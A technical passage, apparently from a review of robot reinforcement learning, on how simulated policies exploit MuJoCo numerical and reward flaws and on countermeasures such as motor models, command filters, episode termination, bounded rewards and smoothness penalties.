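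This would make the cartwheeling HalfCheetah accelerate much more slowly. Six of the 150 W motors from the earlier hardware check would need at least 19 seconds to give a 14 kg robot the kinetic energy of a 50 m/s roll, while the ideal motors in the earlier estimate would need about six seconds.

The curve does less to prevent sudden reversals. At 15 rad/s, half the top speed of such a motor, full forward voltage produces 10 N·m, half the maximum torque. Switching to full reverse voltage would produce −30 N·m, because the voltage generated by the motor's rotation would then add to the supply voltage. A current limit equivalent to 20 N·m would reduce this to −20 N·m, but the torque could still change by 30 N·m between two timesteps.

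MuJoCo 3.7.0, released in April, added a DC motor actuator (*Changelog*, 2026). The actuator can simulate inductance, which makes the current take time to change, along with friction and the effect of temperature on resistance. Current in a small motor usually responds within milliseconds, so inductance has little effect on commands that reverse ten times per second. Motor data sheets usually list a continuous current limit, which the motor can sustain indefinitely without overheating, and a higher limit for short bursts. The modeller should check which one applies.

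### Armature and damping

Armature grows with the square of the gear ratio:

$$I_a = k_g^2\, I_r$$

where $I_r$ is the rotor's inertia, $k_g$ is the gear ratio and $I_a$ is the inertia that the joint experiences. Zakka and colleagues took apart one of their hand's servos and found a rotor that weighed 2 g and had a radius of about 4 mm. Its inertia is only $1.7\times10^{-8}$ kg·m², but the gear ratio of 288 raises this to 0.0014 kg·m² at the joint.

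By comparison, a uniform finger segment 5 cm long and weighing 30 g has an inertia of 0.000025 kg·m² about its joint, so the tiny rotor adds 56 times as much inertia as the segment has. With the same servo stiffness, the joint's natural frequency falls by a factor of about 7.6 and the longest stable timestep rises by the same factor. Without armature, the simulated finger would be unrealistic and prone to numerical instability. Since version 3.7.0, a modeller can specify armature and damping on the actuator, and MuJoCo scales both by the square of the gearing.

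Joint damping lowers resonant peaks, but raising it until the shaking stops can add unrealistic drag. With damping computed implicitly, a damping ratio of about 0.47 would stabilise the 316 rad/s servo at a 10 ms timestep. For that limb, this means a damping of 3 N·m per rad/s, so moving at 10 rad/s would take 30 N·m just to overcome the drag.

Friction in a real gearbox is hard to measure. Zakka and colleagues set the simulated friction to 10% of the servo's maximum torque and varied it widely during training so that the policy could not depend on one value.

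### Models fitted to real motors

Some motors have delays, friction and elastic parts that a short formula describes poorly. In 2019 Hwangbo and colleagues recorded how the actuators of ANYmal, a four-legged robot with springs in its joints, responded to commands. They trained a neural network on these recordings to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and velocities, then used the network in the simulator in place of a motor formula.

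The accuracy of a learned motor model depends on the motion in its recordings. If these contain few rapid reversals, the network may predict the torque during a reversal poorly, and a policy could exploit an overestimate. Other current methods use physical formulas with measured parameters, as in Zakka's hand, or fit a simulator's parameters to recorded motion.

In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) tested the fitting approach on a Franka arm driven by position servos. For each combination of servo stiffness and damping, they made the real arm follow a sinusoidal target and adjusted the simulation to match the arm's motion. They then trained policies for a reaching task in the fitted simulations and ran those policies on the real arm without further training.

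The fit was best for stiff, heavily damped servos, with less than a tenth of the error for the other settings. But these servos produced the largest mismatch between simulation and reality when a policy controlled them. The usual failure was rapid oscillation, although the same servos were stable under smooth commands. Varying the simulation parameters by up to 10% during training did not eliminate the oscillation.

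Bronars and colleagues suggest that a strong servo makes joint flexibility and friction hard to detect during the fitting test, then produces large torques in response to small deviations when a policy reacts to them. Whatever the cause, a motor model that reproduces smooth motion can still be inaccurate for rapid commands. The fitting data should include commands as abrupt as those the policy can send.

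Softer servos may be a practical alternative. Cutting a servo's stiffness to a quarter halves its natural frequency and doubles the longest stable timestep. In simulation, Bronars and colleagues found successful policies at all four extremes of stiffness and damping in each of seven tasks, after tuning how the policy's output set the servo target. These results suggest that a designer can often soften the servos and keep the task learnable.

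### Filtering the commands

A low-pass filter passes slow changes in a command and weakens fast ones. MuJoCo offers two versions with the same time constant $T$. If $u$ is the command and $w$ the filter's output, their updates are

$$w_{n+1} = w_n + \frac{h}{T}(u_n - w_n) \quad\text{(filter)}$$

$$w_{n+1} = w_n + \left(1 - e^{-h/T}\right)(u_n - w_n) \quad\text{(filterexact)}$$

The first version diverges only when $T < h/2$, as calculated earlier. The table shows both outputs over four 10 ms timesteps after the command rises from 0 to 1.

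| Time constant | filter | filterexact | Behaviour of filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.50, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 | 0.39, 0.63, 0.78, 0.86 | Settles smoothly |
| 8 ms | 1.25, 0.94, 1.02, 1.00 | 0.71, 0.92, 0.98, 0.99 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 5 ms | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0.86, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 | Alternates forever |
| 4 ms | 2.50, −1.25, 4.38, −4.06 | 0.92, 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 | Diverges |

The overshoot at 8 ms is still a fault, because the motor receives 25% more than the policy's output. The exact version avoids this but requires computing one exponential. It is the safer choice whenever the time constant is close to the timestep.

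A useful filter needs a much longer time constant. If HalfCheetah fully reverses a motor at every control step, a 50 ms filter reduces the torque to 46% of full strength and replaces its jumps with curves. A smooth 1 Hz command keeps 95% of its strength. The designer should clip the command before filtering it, or the policy can learn to cancel the smoothing with exaggerated commands. The policy should also observe the filter's output or its own previous commands, because the torque now depends on earlier commands too.

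Xu and Tran's experiment shows what can happen on hardware without a filter. They trained a policy to swing up a pendulum attached to a cart. Every 10 ms, the policy set the voltage of the cart's motor between −10 and 10 V. It succeeded in a noiseless simulation. On the real machine, it twice changed the voltage by more than 15 V within 0.02 s. The cart slipped as it changed direction, and its plastic wheel broke after about two seconds.

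A coarse integrator and an ideal motor are both poor explanations for this failure. Xu and Tran used RK4, and their equations included the motor's opposing voltage, so torque fell with speed. Their simulation reproduced the violent switching when they added moderate noise. The simulated wheel could not slip or break, so nothing in training rewarded the policy for protecting it.

They then passed the policy's output through a low-pass filter with a time constant of 0.3 s, both in training and on the hardware. With a 10 ms step, this limits the voltage change to 67 V/s, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. They also varied some of the model's parameters during training. One of the new controllers worked on the hardware, usually taking 15 to 40 seconds to bring the pendulum upright and stabilise it. In simulation, the same swing-up policy brought the pendulum close to upright in about two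 seconds.

The study does not isolate the benefit of the filter, because Xu and Tran also changed the training conditions and did not run matched controllers with and without a filter on the machine. All the other controllers they trained for the comparison failed in the laboratory, including one that left the pendulum swinging for 200 seconds. Filtering can protect a mechanism from abrupt commands, but it does not ensure that a policy trained in simulation will work on the real machine.

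The time constant also has to suit the task. With its pivot held still, this pendulum's lean would grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 0.21 s near the upright position. A filter with a 0.3 s lag would respond slowly compared with the fall, making balancing much harder. Xu and Tran applied the filter to the swing-up policy and used a separate policy for balancing, which they had successfully run on the machine without a filter.

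### Fewer commands per second

Lengthening the control step strictly limits how often a policy can reverse a motor. Bronars and colleagues tested this by training new policies at 10, 20, 50 and 100 commands per second for every servo setting. They classified a run on the real arm as jittering if the standard deviation of any joint's velocity exceeded 0.04 rad/s during the last two seconds.

The share of runs that jittered fell from 21.8% at 100 commands per second to 5.0% at 10 per second, with the sharpest drop between 50 and 20. The median deviation was 0.675 rad/s in the jittering runs and 0.001 rad/s in the settled ones, so the threshold separated two clearly different kinds of motion. These medians do not measure how much a lower command rate reduced the shaking within a run.

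Bronars and colleagues propose that a longer control step lets the joints settle before the policy reacts again, giving it less opportunity to amplify a brief disturbance into an oscillation. The policy also controls the arm less finely as a result. Their experiment used one arm and a reaching task, with training tasks adapted from NVIDIA's Isaac Lab. It supports lowering the command rate to reduce jitter on hardware, but it did not test whether doing so stops a policy from exploiting MuJoCo's integration errors.

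Running an existing policy at a lower command rate is riskier than training a new one at that rate, because a policy that pushes a joint back like a stiff spring becomes less stable if each push lasts longer. Hardware can also limit the command rate. Zakka and colleagues reduced their robot hand's rate from 150 to 20 commands per second, in both simulation and reality, because its USB driver caused jitter at higher rates.

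### Ending the episode when the physics fails

MuJoCo's automatic reset can leave a training episode running after a numerical failure, so the task's code should check for failures itself after each control step. Before calculating the reward, it should look for physics warnings and for undefined or huge values in the new state. If it finds any, it should give no reward for that step and end the episode.

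The training algorithm must treat a simulator crash as a true ending, with no future reward. Many algorithms handle a time limit differently, by estimating the reward the policy would have received if the episode had continued. After a crash, that estimate could include reward from an impossible state. The *DeepMind Control Suite* tasks return a discount factor at the end of each episode to distinguish the two cases, with 0 for a true ending and 1 for a time limit.

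Ending an episode with zero reward discourages crashes only if continuing would earn more than zero. In Xu and Tran's swing-up task, every term of the reward is zero or negative, and their successful controller scored about −1,371 over a seven-second simulated episode. If a policy could crash the simulation immediately and receive zero, crashing would be the best strategy. The designer can prevent this by adding a large penalty for a crash or by keeping ordinary rewards from falling below zero, as Zakka and colleagues do in their walking tasks by clipping the total reward at each step.

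The rule also lets a policy keep all the reward it collected before the failure. A cartwheeling HalfCheetah that collects 50 points per control step and crashes after 40.42 seconds ends with about 40,000 points, roughly eight times the return of the agents with the expert's settings. Removing the whole episode's reward would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also penalize all the sound movements before the crash.

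Ending the episode earlier can stop some exploits before the numbers overflow. When Zakka and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to stand up after a fall, they ended the episode if the robot's power exceeded 400 W. For handstands, they gradually lowered the limit from 400 to 200 W. This rule catches violent motion that MuJoCo would accept, but a single joint chattering at 40 W, as in the earlier servo example, could stay well below the limit.

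### Bounding the reward for each control step

The Control Suite keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 1, except in one domain with unbounded commands and rewards. An episode of 1,000 steps can therefore earn at most 1,000 points. If a fault threw the cheetah 1,000 m in a single control step, that step would earn at most 1 point in the Control Suite, compared with 20,000 in HalfCheetah.

The cap and the ending rule work better together. In the Control Suite's cheetah task, a robot that rolled at 50 m/s and crashed after 808 of its 1,000 steps would earn at most 808 points, while one that ran at 10 m/s for the whole episode would earn 1,000. Running would beat that score only at steady speeds above about 8.1 m/s.

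A reward that peaks at a target speed is stricter than one that levels off. The walking tasks from Zakka and colleagues reward a robot for matching a commanded velocity:

$$r = k\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v_{\text{cmd}} - v\rVert^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ m²/s², for example, a robot moving 1 m/s too fast receives about 2% of the maximum reward, so a sudden burst of speed lowers its reward. The formula doesn't suit a task where the goal is the highest possible speed, and it still rewards a robot that reaches the commanded speed by vibrating.

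Clipping the total reward at zero has the drawback that, once the penalties in a step outweigh the positive terms, more violent motion doesn't lower the reward for that step any further.

### Invalid values in parallel training

When thousands of simulations run together on a graphics card, one failure can spoil the training of all of them. Overflow can produce NaN, the marker for an undefined number, and any sum or average that includes a NaN is also NaN. A single NaN reward in the average that updates the policy can therefore turn the network's weights into NaN. Clipping the rewards does not help, because the clip functions in common array libraries leave NaN unchanged.

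Ordinary rules for ending an episode can also miss numerical failures. Zakka and colleagues end joystick-controlled walking episodes when the robot turns upside down. If a program detects this by checking whether the vertical component of the torso's upward direction is below zero, the check returns false for a NaN and the episode continues. The program needs an explicit test for invalid numbers.

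mjlab's *NaN Guard* describes how one current framework for training with MuJoCo on graphics cards handles them. The guard looks for undefined and infinite values after each step in the positions, velocities, accelerations, sensor readings and the contact solver's starting guess. It stores the 100 most recent states and saves them to disk at the first failure, so that a developer can replay the motion that led to it. The guard is off by default.

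A separate option ends only the affected simulations while the others continue, and it treats each as a true ending, not a time limit. The developers call it "a band-aid, not a cure" because, for example, if the physics fails whenever a robot grasps an object, the policy never receives the reward for grasping and cannot learn the task. They recommend finding the cause first and monitoring how often the option ends an episode. Neither tool detects a finite but impossible speed, so a task also needs limits on speed or energy.

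According to MuJoCo's documentation for its GPU versions, a program can reset only the finished simulations in a batch, giving them fresh states. The usual method for this works in the version built on the JAX library but needs changes in the one built on NVIDIA's Warp.

### Testing the task with learning agents

Tassa's team tested the tasks with learning agents because humans cannot play them like video games. According to *DeepMind Control Suite*, other researchers had spent more than ten person-years testing the Atari games in an earlier benchmark. A task entered the main benchmark only if the team judged its physics "stable and non-exploitable" and at least one agent could solve it correctly. Tasks that no agent could solve went into a separate set.

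This directly tests whether training finds an exploit, and it can reveal faults that nobody thought to check for. But a clean result applies only to the algorithms, settings and amount of training tested. HalfCheetah, from a different benchmark, was already a standard task when automatic tuning led agents to learn the cartwheel.

Changing a simulator to make it faster can also invalidate earlier tests. When Zakka and colleagues adapted the Control Suite for graphics cards, they changed the timestep in several tasks and reduced the accuracy or detail of the contact calculations in others. Their cheetah model limits the constraint solver to four iterations and the simulation to six contact points. These choices may be reasonable, but the modified tasks need a new search for exploits because the original agents ran under different physics.

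## Safeguards in the policy and the training objective

Filters and longer control steps restrict the commands that reach the motors. A designer can also change what the algorithm learns, either by penalising rapid changes in the commands or by training the policy in many slightly different simulations.

### Penalties on changes in the command

HalfCheetah's penalty depends on the size of each command. Two common alternatives depend on its first and second differences:

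$$c_1 = w_1\sum_i (a_{i,t}-a_{i,t-1})^2, \qquad c_2 = w_2\sum_i (a_{i,t}-2a_{i,t-1}+a_{i,t-2})^2$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the command to motor $i$ at control step $t$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. The first penalty measures how much the command has changed since the last control step, and the second measures how much that change has itself changed. For one motor at full strength, the charges per control step before weighting are:

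| Commands | Size | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Both penalties are small for slow movement. In HalfCheetah, a smooth 1 Hz command that swings between −1 and 1 incurs a first-difference penalty of about 0.05 per control step and a second-difference penalty of about 0.005. The second-difference penalty is zero for a command that rises at a constant rate, so it restricts fast, steady movement less.

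With $w_1 = 0.1$, reversing all six of HalfCheetah's motors at every control step would be penalized 2.4 points per step, equal to the reward for 12 cm of travel. A vibration that adds more than 12 cm of travel per step would still increase the total reward. The 50 m/s cartwheel covered about 2.5 m per control step, so a penalty of this size would hardly have affected it.

A penalty in the reward also affects the policy only through trial and error. Exploration noise with standard deviation $\delta$ adds an average of $2\delta^2$ per motor to the squared first difference, regardless of the policy's output before the noise is added. Xie and colleagues add that designers usually keep the penalty small to protect the task reward, which can make the penalty ineffective on difficult tasks. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues,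 2026) cites earlier studies in which such penalties increased oscillation when the task reward was sparse.

Smoothness penalties in the reward can work well. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), which trains a humanoid to track recorded motion, removing them increased the high-frequency energy of the commands on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips.

### Smoothness in the training loss

An algorithm can penalise the network directly instead of waiting for the reward to reveal the cost of switching. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* introduced this idea as CAPS, short for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness. It adds two terms to the loss that training minimises:

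$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_T\lVert\mu(s_t)-\mu(s_{t+1})\rVert^2 + \lambda_S\lVert\mu(s_t)-\mu(\tilde s)\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the algorithm's usual loss and $\mu(s)$ is the network's output in state $s$, before exploration noise. The temporal term, weighted by $\lambda_T$, penalizes differences between successive outputs. The spatial term, weighted by $\lambda_S$, penalizes differences between the outputs for $s_t$ and a nearby state $\tilde s$, which CAPS draws from a Gaussian around $s_t$.

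Because the algorithm can differentiate these terms, it can compute how to change each network weight to make the output smoother. The loss also applies to the network's output before the training code clips it. If the output alternates between +3 and −3, the clipped commands differ by only 2, but the temporal term penalizes the full difference of 6.

Ahn and colleagues use the chain rule to show why a real robot may need both terms. Let $J$ be the policy's Jacobian, the table of derivatives that describes how each command changes with each observation. If sensor noise $\epsilon$ disturbs the observation, then

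$$\left\lVert\frac{da}{dt}\right\rVert \le \left\lVert J\frac{ds}{dt}\right\rVert + \lVert J\rVert\left\lVert\frac{d\epsilon}{dt}\right\rVert$$

In a simulation with exact observations, noise contributes nothing to changes in the motor commands, so only the policy's response along its actual path matters. On hardware, noise can shift the observation in any direction, so the policy should be insensitive to shifts in every direction.

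Excessive smoothing prevents useful responses. Kobayashi's *L2C2* (2022) points out that the temporal term links each state to the next along the whole trajectory, which pulls the policy toward a constant output. The spatial term in CAPS also applies the same neighbourhood size everywhere. L2C2 instead chooses nearby states from the robot's own movement:

$$\tilde s_j = s_{t,j} + \epsilon_j\,(s_{t+1,j}-s_{t,j}), \qquad -1\le\epsilon_j\le 1$$

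where $j$ numbers the observations and each $\epsilon_j$ is random. The neighbourhood therefore shrinks when the robot moves little between control steps.

*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) gives three reasons why L2C2 smooths too weakly. One is that it was meant to give closer states more weight, but it measured closeness by the largest $|\epsilon_j|$, which is nearly always close to 1 when there are many observations. With HalfCheetah's 17 observations, the largest averages 0.94. At that value, the usual settings give a weight only about 6% above its minimum, and the minimum is itself a hundredth of the maximum.

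L2C2 also measured the difference between two policy outputs on a scale with an upper limit. When the outputs differed greatly, the measure levelled off and stopped guiding the network, so the loss did little to reduce the abrupt switching it was meant to prevent. Finally, L2C2 averaged the loss over all the training data, so mild cases diluted the worst ones. The revised version corrects the distance, uses a measure without an upper limit and emphasises the worst cases. Kobayashi and Yamanaka report stronger smoothing without loss of control performance on three benchmark tasks with two algorithms.

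### Limits on the policy's gradient

Comparing pairs of states only samples the policy's sensitivity. Lipschitz-constrained policies, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use a derivative. The name comes from the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. Their penalty is the squared gradient, with respect to the state, of the log-probability of the command that the policy tried. For Gaussian noise of fixed size, this is proportional to

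$$\lVert J^{T}(a-\mu)\rVert^2$$

where $a-\mu$ is the exploration noise in that command. Each sample therefore tests the policy's sensitivity in one random direction.

The action Jacobian penalty from Xie and colleagues (2026) covers every direction at once by summing the squares of all the derivatives:

$$L_{\text{Jac}} = \lVert J\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j}\right)^2$$

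This works well against the instability of a policy that acts like a stiff spring, because halving the relevant derivatives halves the spring's stiffness. If $\omega H = 1$ initially, where $\omega$ is the natural frequency and $H$ is the control step, halving the stiffness reduces the growth in the joint's squared amplitude from 50% to 25% per control step.

Both penalties are expensive because training must differentiate a derivative. In Xie's tests with an ordinary network, the Jacobian penalty made each training iteration about 1.5 times slower and nearly doubled the number of iterations, so training took almost three times as long. The team avoided most of this cost with a Linear Policy Net, which calculates commands as

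$$a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + \hat a_t$$

where $\hat a_t$ contains the joint angles of the motion to imitate. The network produces $K_t$ and $k_t$ from that reference motion alone, so the Jacobian is simply $K_t$. The design therefore needs a reference motion, which a task such as HalfCheetah does not have.

Xie and colleagues compared the methods on three imitation tasks in MuJoCo, with three training runs each. The policies issued 30 commands per second, so these could contain frequencies up to 15 Hz. The table shows the percentage of command energy at frequencies above 10 Hz, which the team considers unnatural for human movement.

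| Training method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| First-difference penalty, weight 0.01 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| First-difference penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| First-difference penalty, weight 1 | 1.5 | Failed to learn | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz-constrained policy | 9.5 | 33.5 | 21.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
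| Jacobian penalty, Linear Policy Net | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The Jacobian penalty worked on all three tasks with the same weight. Policies trained with a first-difference penalty weighted at 0.1 also learned all three, and gave a lower figure than the Linear Policy Net on the backflip, though they learned that task more slowly. The evidence therefore supports using the Jacobian penalty mainly to avoid tuning.

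The poor result for Lipschitz-constrained policies may come from the penalty's weight. Averaged over the noise, $\lVert J^T(a-\mu)\rVert^2$ equals $\delta^2\lVert J\rVert_F^2$, and $\delta^2$ was 0.01 in these experiments. Xie and colleagues gave both penalties a weight of 10. If they calculated the Lipschitz penalty in this form, it was on average a hundred times weaker than the other, which would explain why it did little better than no smoothing.

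Commands can change quickly even when the Jacobian is small. Xie and colleagues note that their penalty limits how sensitive the commands are to the state but not how fast they change over time, so the commands can still vary rapidly during a backflip, when the state changes quickly. In a Linear Policy Net, $k_t$ can even alternate on a fixed schedule without adding to the Jacobian penalty.

### ASAP and the return to a single temporal term

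Another approach is to use the simulator's own transitions to decide which states count as nearby. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, call their method ASAP. It treats states as similar if they could follow from the same previous state. A second output of the network, $p$, learns to predict the next command from that previous state, and the policy incurs a loss for departing from the prediction:

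$$L_S = \lVert\mu(s_t)-p(s_{t-1})\rVert^2$$

ASAP adds a second-difference loss from *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a method known as Grad-CAPS:

$$L_T = \left\lVert\frac{d_{t+1}-d_t}{\varepsilon+\tanh(d_{t+1}+d_t)}\right\rVert^2, \qquad d_t = a_t-a_{t-1}$$

Here $d_t$ is the change in the command at control step $t$. The denominator adjusts for the size of the overall change, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. When a command alternates between two values, successive changes cancel, so the denominator shrinks to $\varepsilon$ and the loss becomes very large. A steady ramp has a numerator of zero, so its loss is zero.

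On six Gymnasium tasks with PPO, ASAP lowered the spectrum-based smoothness score (lower means smoother commands) by an average of 43.3%. In Hopper the score fell by 89.5%, but the mean return also fell, from 2,902 to 2,691, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to excessive smoothing where the robot needs rapid changes. The return fell further with CAPS and L2C2, to 2,362 and 2,345. The standard deviations were around 1,000, so the ranking by return is uncertain.

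A team including Kwak and Hwang later dropped the spatial term. Ahn and colleagues show that the temporal term already provides some spatial smoothing. If two states can lead to the same next state, the temporal term pulls both of their commands toward the command for that next state. They prove that the average squared difference between two such commands is at most twice the average temporal penalty. Nearby states often share possible next states, so the policy should become less sensitive to small differences in state.

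Their method, CATS, increases the temporal penalty steadily during training:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \frac{k}{K}\,\lambda\,\lVert\mu(s_t)-\mu(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

where $k$ is the number of control steps so far and $K$ is the planned total. The policy can first learn to move and then learn to move smoothly. The table gives the mean return and smoothness score on three locomotion tasks with PPO.

| Method | Ant: return / smoothness | Hopper: return / smoothness | Walker: return / smoothness |
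|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1,411 / 1.46 | 2,658 / 1.16 | 3,510 / 1.68 |
| CAPS | 1,873 / 1.22 | 2,440 / 0.47 | 3,626 / 0.51 |
| L2C2 | 1,262 / 1.52 | 2,704 / 1.50 | 3,342 / 1.74 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,354 / 1.18 | 3,309 / 0.58 | 3,384 / 0.63 |
| ASAP | 2,807 / 1.11 | 2,780 / 0.44 | 3,754 / 0.49 |
| CATS | 2,973 / 0.13 | 3,002 / 0.22 | 4,071 / 0.41 |

CATS was the smoothest of the tested methods in nine of ten combinations of task and algorithm. The exception was a lunar landing task with PPO, where a network called LipsNet++ was smoother but averaged a return of 134.5, compared with 227.2 for CATS.

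CATS removed most of the high-frequency commands, and the mean return rose on Ant, Hopper and Walker under both PPO and SAC. If the unsmoothed policies had owed much of their return to vibration, the return should have fallen, so much of their rapid switching was probably unnecessary. Policies could still exploit the simulator in other tasks or under more intensive optimisation, such as the search that produced the HalfCheetah cartwheels.

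### Fast reactions

Smoothing can interfere when a robot trips and needs to reverse a motor immediately, or when a skill needs abrupt commands. The failed backflip and the lower Hopper returns support this objection. Xie and colleagues also note that filtering commands weakens a character's response to disturbances.

A first-difference penalty is small for a single emergency correction but large for sustained vibration. With a weight of $w$, the penalty for a full reversal is $4w$ in one control step, or $4w/n$ in total if the policy spreads the reversal evenly over $n$ steps. At $w = 0.1$, an immediate reversal loses 0.4 points, equal to the reward for 2 cm of travel in HalfCheetah, while reversing a motor at every control step loses 8 points per second. Avoiding a fall will usually be worth 0.4 points. A filter, by contrast, delays every sudden command, including useful ones.

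The experiments also suggest that moderate smoothing still allows dynamic movement. Xie's policies learned the backflip with a weight of 0.1, and on walking and footwork even the heaviest penalty improved the final imitation, although it slowed learning. Kobayashi and Yamanaka report that their smoothed policy made a real four-legged robot more robust to sudden changes in its commanded speed and saved energy.

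A changed speed command isn't a physical push, so measuring smoothing's effect on push recovery would require applying identical pushes to policies trained with and without it and comparing how often they fall.

Gradually increasing the penalty, as CATS does, may protect fast skills, but it also gives the policy time to discover a vibration exploit before the penalty is strong. Ahn's results show no sign of this problem on the tasks tested. *PhySA*, a 2026 study of humanoid walking, warns that a penalty added too late can fail to remove a jerky gait the policy has already learned.

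### PhySA: smoother joints but short episodes

In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid in Gymnasium's Humanoid-v5 task with a locomotion reward. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, also scored how the gait looked. A separate program adjusted the physical penalties between training phases, for example by penalizing commands to fast-moving joints more heavily.

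In the main run, mechanical power per step was 569 W, 43.1% lower than the 1,000 W with Prompt2Policy, a baseline that also uses a vision-language model. Joint acceleration was 59.5% lower. But these figures come from one training run of each method. When Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison from scratch with three random seeds, joint acceleration was only 7.2% lower, and the difference was not statistically significant.

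The episodes were also short. The PhySA humanoid lasted an average of 123.5 control steps, or about 1.9 s, compared with 78.5 steps for the baseline and 243.8 for a policy trained with ordinary PPO. The measurements therefore describe the first moments of walking rather than a sustained gait.

With the smoother policy, average torque rose by 6% while joint speed fell by 35%, and 92.8% of the commands were at their limits. The policy held most joints nearly still and moved only a few. The first-difference penalty depends only on how much a command changes between steps, so holding a motor at its limit incurs no penalty.

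Fu and colleagues also tested a deliberately bad reward that added five times the mean size of the commands and three times their mean change. The resulting policy fell after 2.16 s, while the PhySA policy completed the same test. The average command size was about 0.34 for both policies, but the badly rewarded policy changed its commands more abruptly, so a penalty on size alone would have barely distinguished them. The test shows that rewarding rapid changes can produce unstable motion, but not that the policy exploited a numerical error.

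Another comparison method, Eureka, uses a language model to write the reward. Its humanoids oscillated their legs while standing in place and collected the reward for staying upright. In 150 test episodes across three training runs, they moved less than 3 mm from the start. This behavior exploits the reward but doesn't require faulty physics.

The vision-language scores would have been a poor defence against jerky motion, because all four models tested gave higher scores to clips with higher joint acceleration (average correlation 0.66).

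Fu and colleagues then retrained the humanoid in MuJoCo with a physics timestep of 1/60 s, more than five times the usual 3 ms, while keeping the command rate essentially the same. Joint acceleration rose almost fivefold, which they attribute to contact spikes that shorter timesteps would have averaged out. But a longer timestep spreads an ordinary impact over more time, which should lower the measured acceleration, so the increase suggests that the simulated motion itself became rougher. The experiment does not show whether the rougher motion earned reward. PhySA's smoothness gain disappeared in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, where joint acceleration was only 1 to 2% lower, within random variation.

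### Exploits that need no rapid commands

A policy can pass every smoothness test and still exploit the simulator. Box surfing, servo chatter around a fixed target, and the instability caused by slowly folding a limb all occur without rapid commands.

The penalty on rapid commands has an upper limit because the commands themselves are limited, but HalfCheetah's reward for speed has none. An exploit that produces enough speed can therefore outweigh the penalty, so smoothing works best alongside a bounded reward and an accurate simulation.

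### Randomising the robot and its motors

Training can make an exploit unreliable by changing the simulation from one episode to the next. The designer draws a set of parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction, delays and servo gains, from a chosen range. The algorithm then maximises the average return over that range:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ with those parameters. This reduces the value of an exploit that needs exact tuning, such as pushing a ramp into a corner at a particular angle. But if the exploit earns enough when it works, it can survive. One that gains 1,000 points when it succeeds and loses 100 when it fails still pays if it works in more than about 9% of episodes.

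A policy can still exploit resonance when training varies a joint's inertia. The earlier joint with a damping ratio of 0.05 has a gain of 10 at its natural frequency. If training varies its inertia by up to 30% either way and the policy keeps driving at the original frequency, the average gain only falls to about 6. A policy that observes the joint's velocity can achieve a higher gain by pushing in the direction the joint is moving, which adjusts the driving frequency to each new inertia.

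Random delays disrupt this strategy more effectively. If a smooth oscillating push lags behind the joint's velocity by a time $D$, the average power it supplies at frequency $f$ is multiplied by $\cos(2\pi fD)$. At 10 Hz, a delay of 25 ms reduces the average power to zero, and a delay of 50 ms makes the motor oppose the motion. If the delay is uniformly distributed between 0 and 50 ms, the average power at 10 Hz is zero, while a 1 Hz movement keeps about 98% of its power. This protection weakens if the policy can infer the delay from its past observations and commands.

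Some exploits work across the whole range. Box surfing works with any mass, although a heavier box accelerates more slowly. Mass also makes little difference to the violent bounce from an underdamped MuJoCo contact, because the engine scales contact force to inertia. As long as the program recalculates that scaling when it changes the masses, a landing that multiplies a light body's kinetic energy by 39 does the same to a heavy body's. Varying the contact's damping ratio would be more useful, since the bounce disappears at a ratio of 1.

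Randomisation can cause numerical instability. Raising a servo's stiffness by 20% and lowering the limb's inertia by 20% increases the natural frequency by 22%. For an undamped joint, this would raise $\omega h$ from 1.8 to about 2.2, above the stability limit of 2. The designer should choose the timestep for the least stable combination of parameters rather than for the average robot.

### Several timesteps or several engines

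Training could target integration errors directly by varying the physics timestep and adjusting the frame skip to keep the control step fixed. Fu and colleagues changed the timestep for a separate training condition, but neither they nor the smoothing studies above randomised it during training. The likely effect can be worked out from the earlier hypothetical comparison, in which a running cheetah covers 500 m at any timestep, while a rolling one covers 2,500 m at 10 ms but would cover only 100 m in the exact solution.

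Suppose training uses timesteps of 10, 5 and 2.5 ms equally often, and the roller covers 100 m at both shorter timesteps. Its average is 900 m, so training would still favour rolling. To favour running, the designer could leave out the 10 ms timestep or train for the worst result in the set. However, Singha notes that methods that optimise the worst case over plausible models often produce overly cautious policies. Using all three timesteps equally often would also require about 2.3 times as many physics calculations as using 10 ms alone.

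*PolySim* (2025) applies the same idea to whole physics engines by training one humanoid policy in several simulators at once. It argues that a policy trained in one simulator inherits that simulator's bias, and that varying masses or friction within one engine only partly corrects this. When training uses several engines, exploiting a flaw specific to one of them would earn reward in only some episodes.

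As with timesteps, a large enough gain in one engine could outweigh poor results in the others. A policy can also still gain the full reward from exploiting errors that all the engines share. If every simulator models the robot's motors without a speed limit, for example, the policy can rely on speeds that real motors can't reach.
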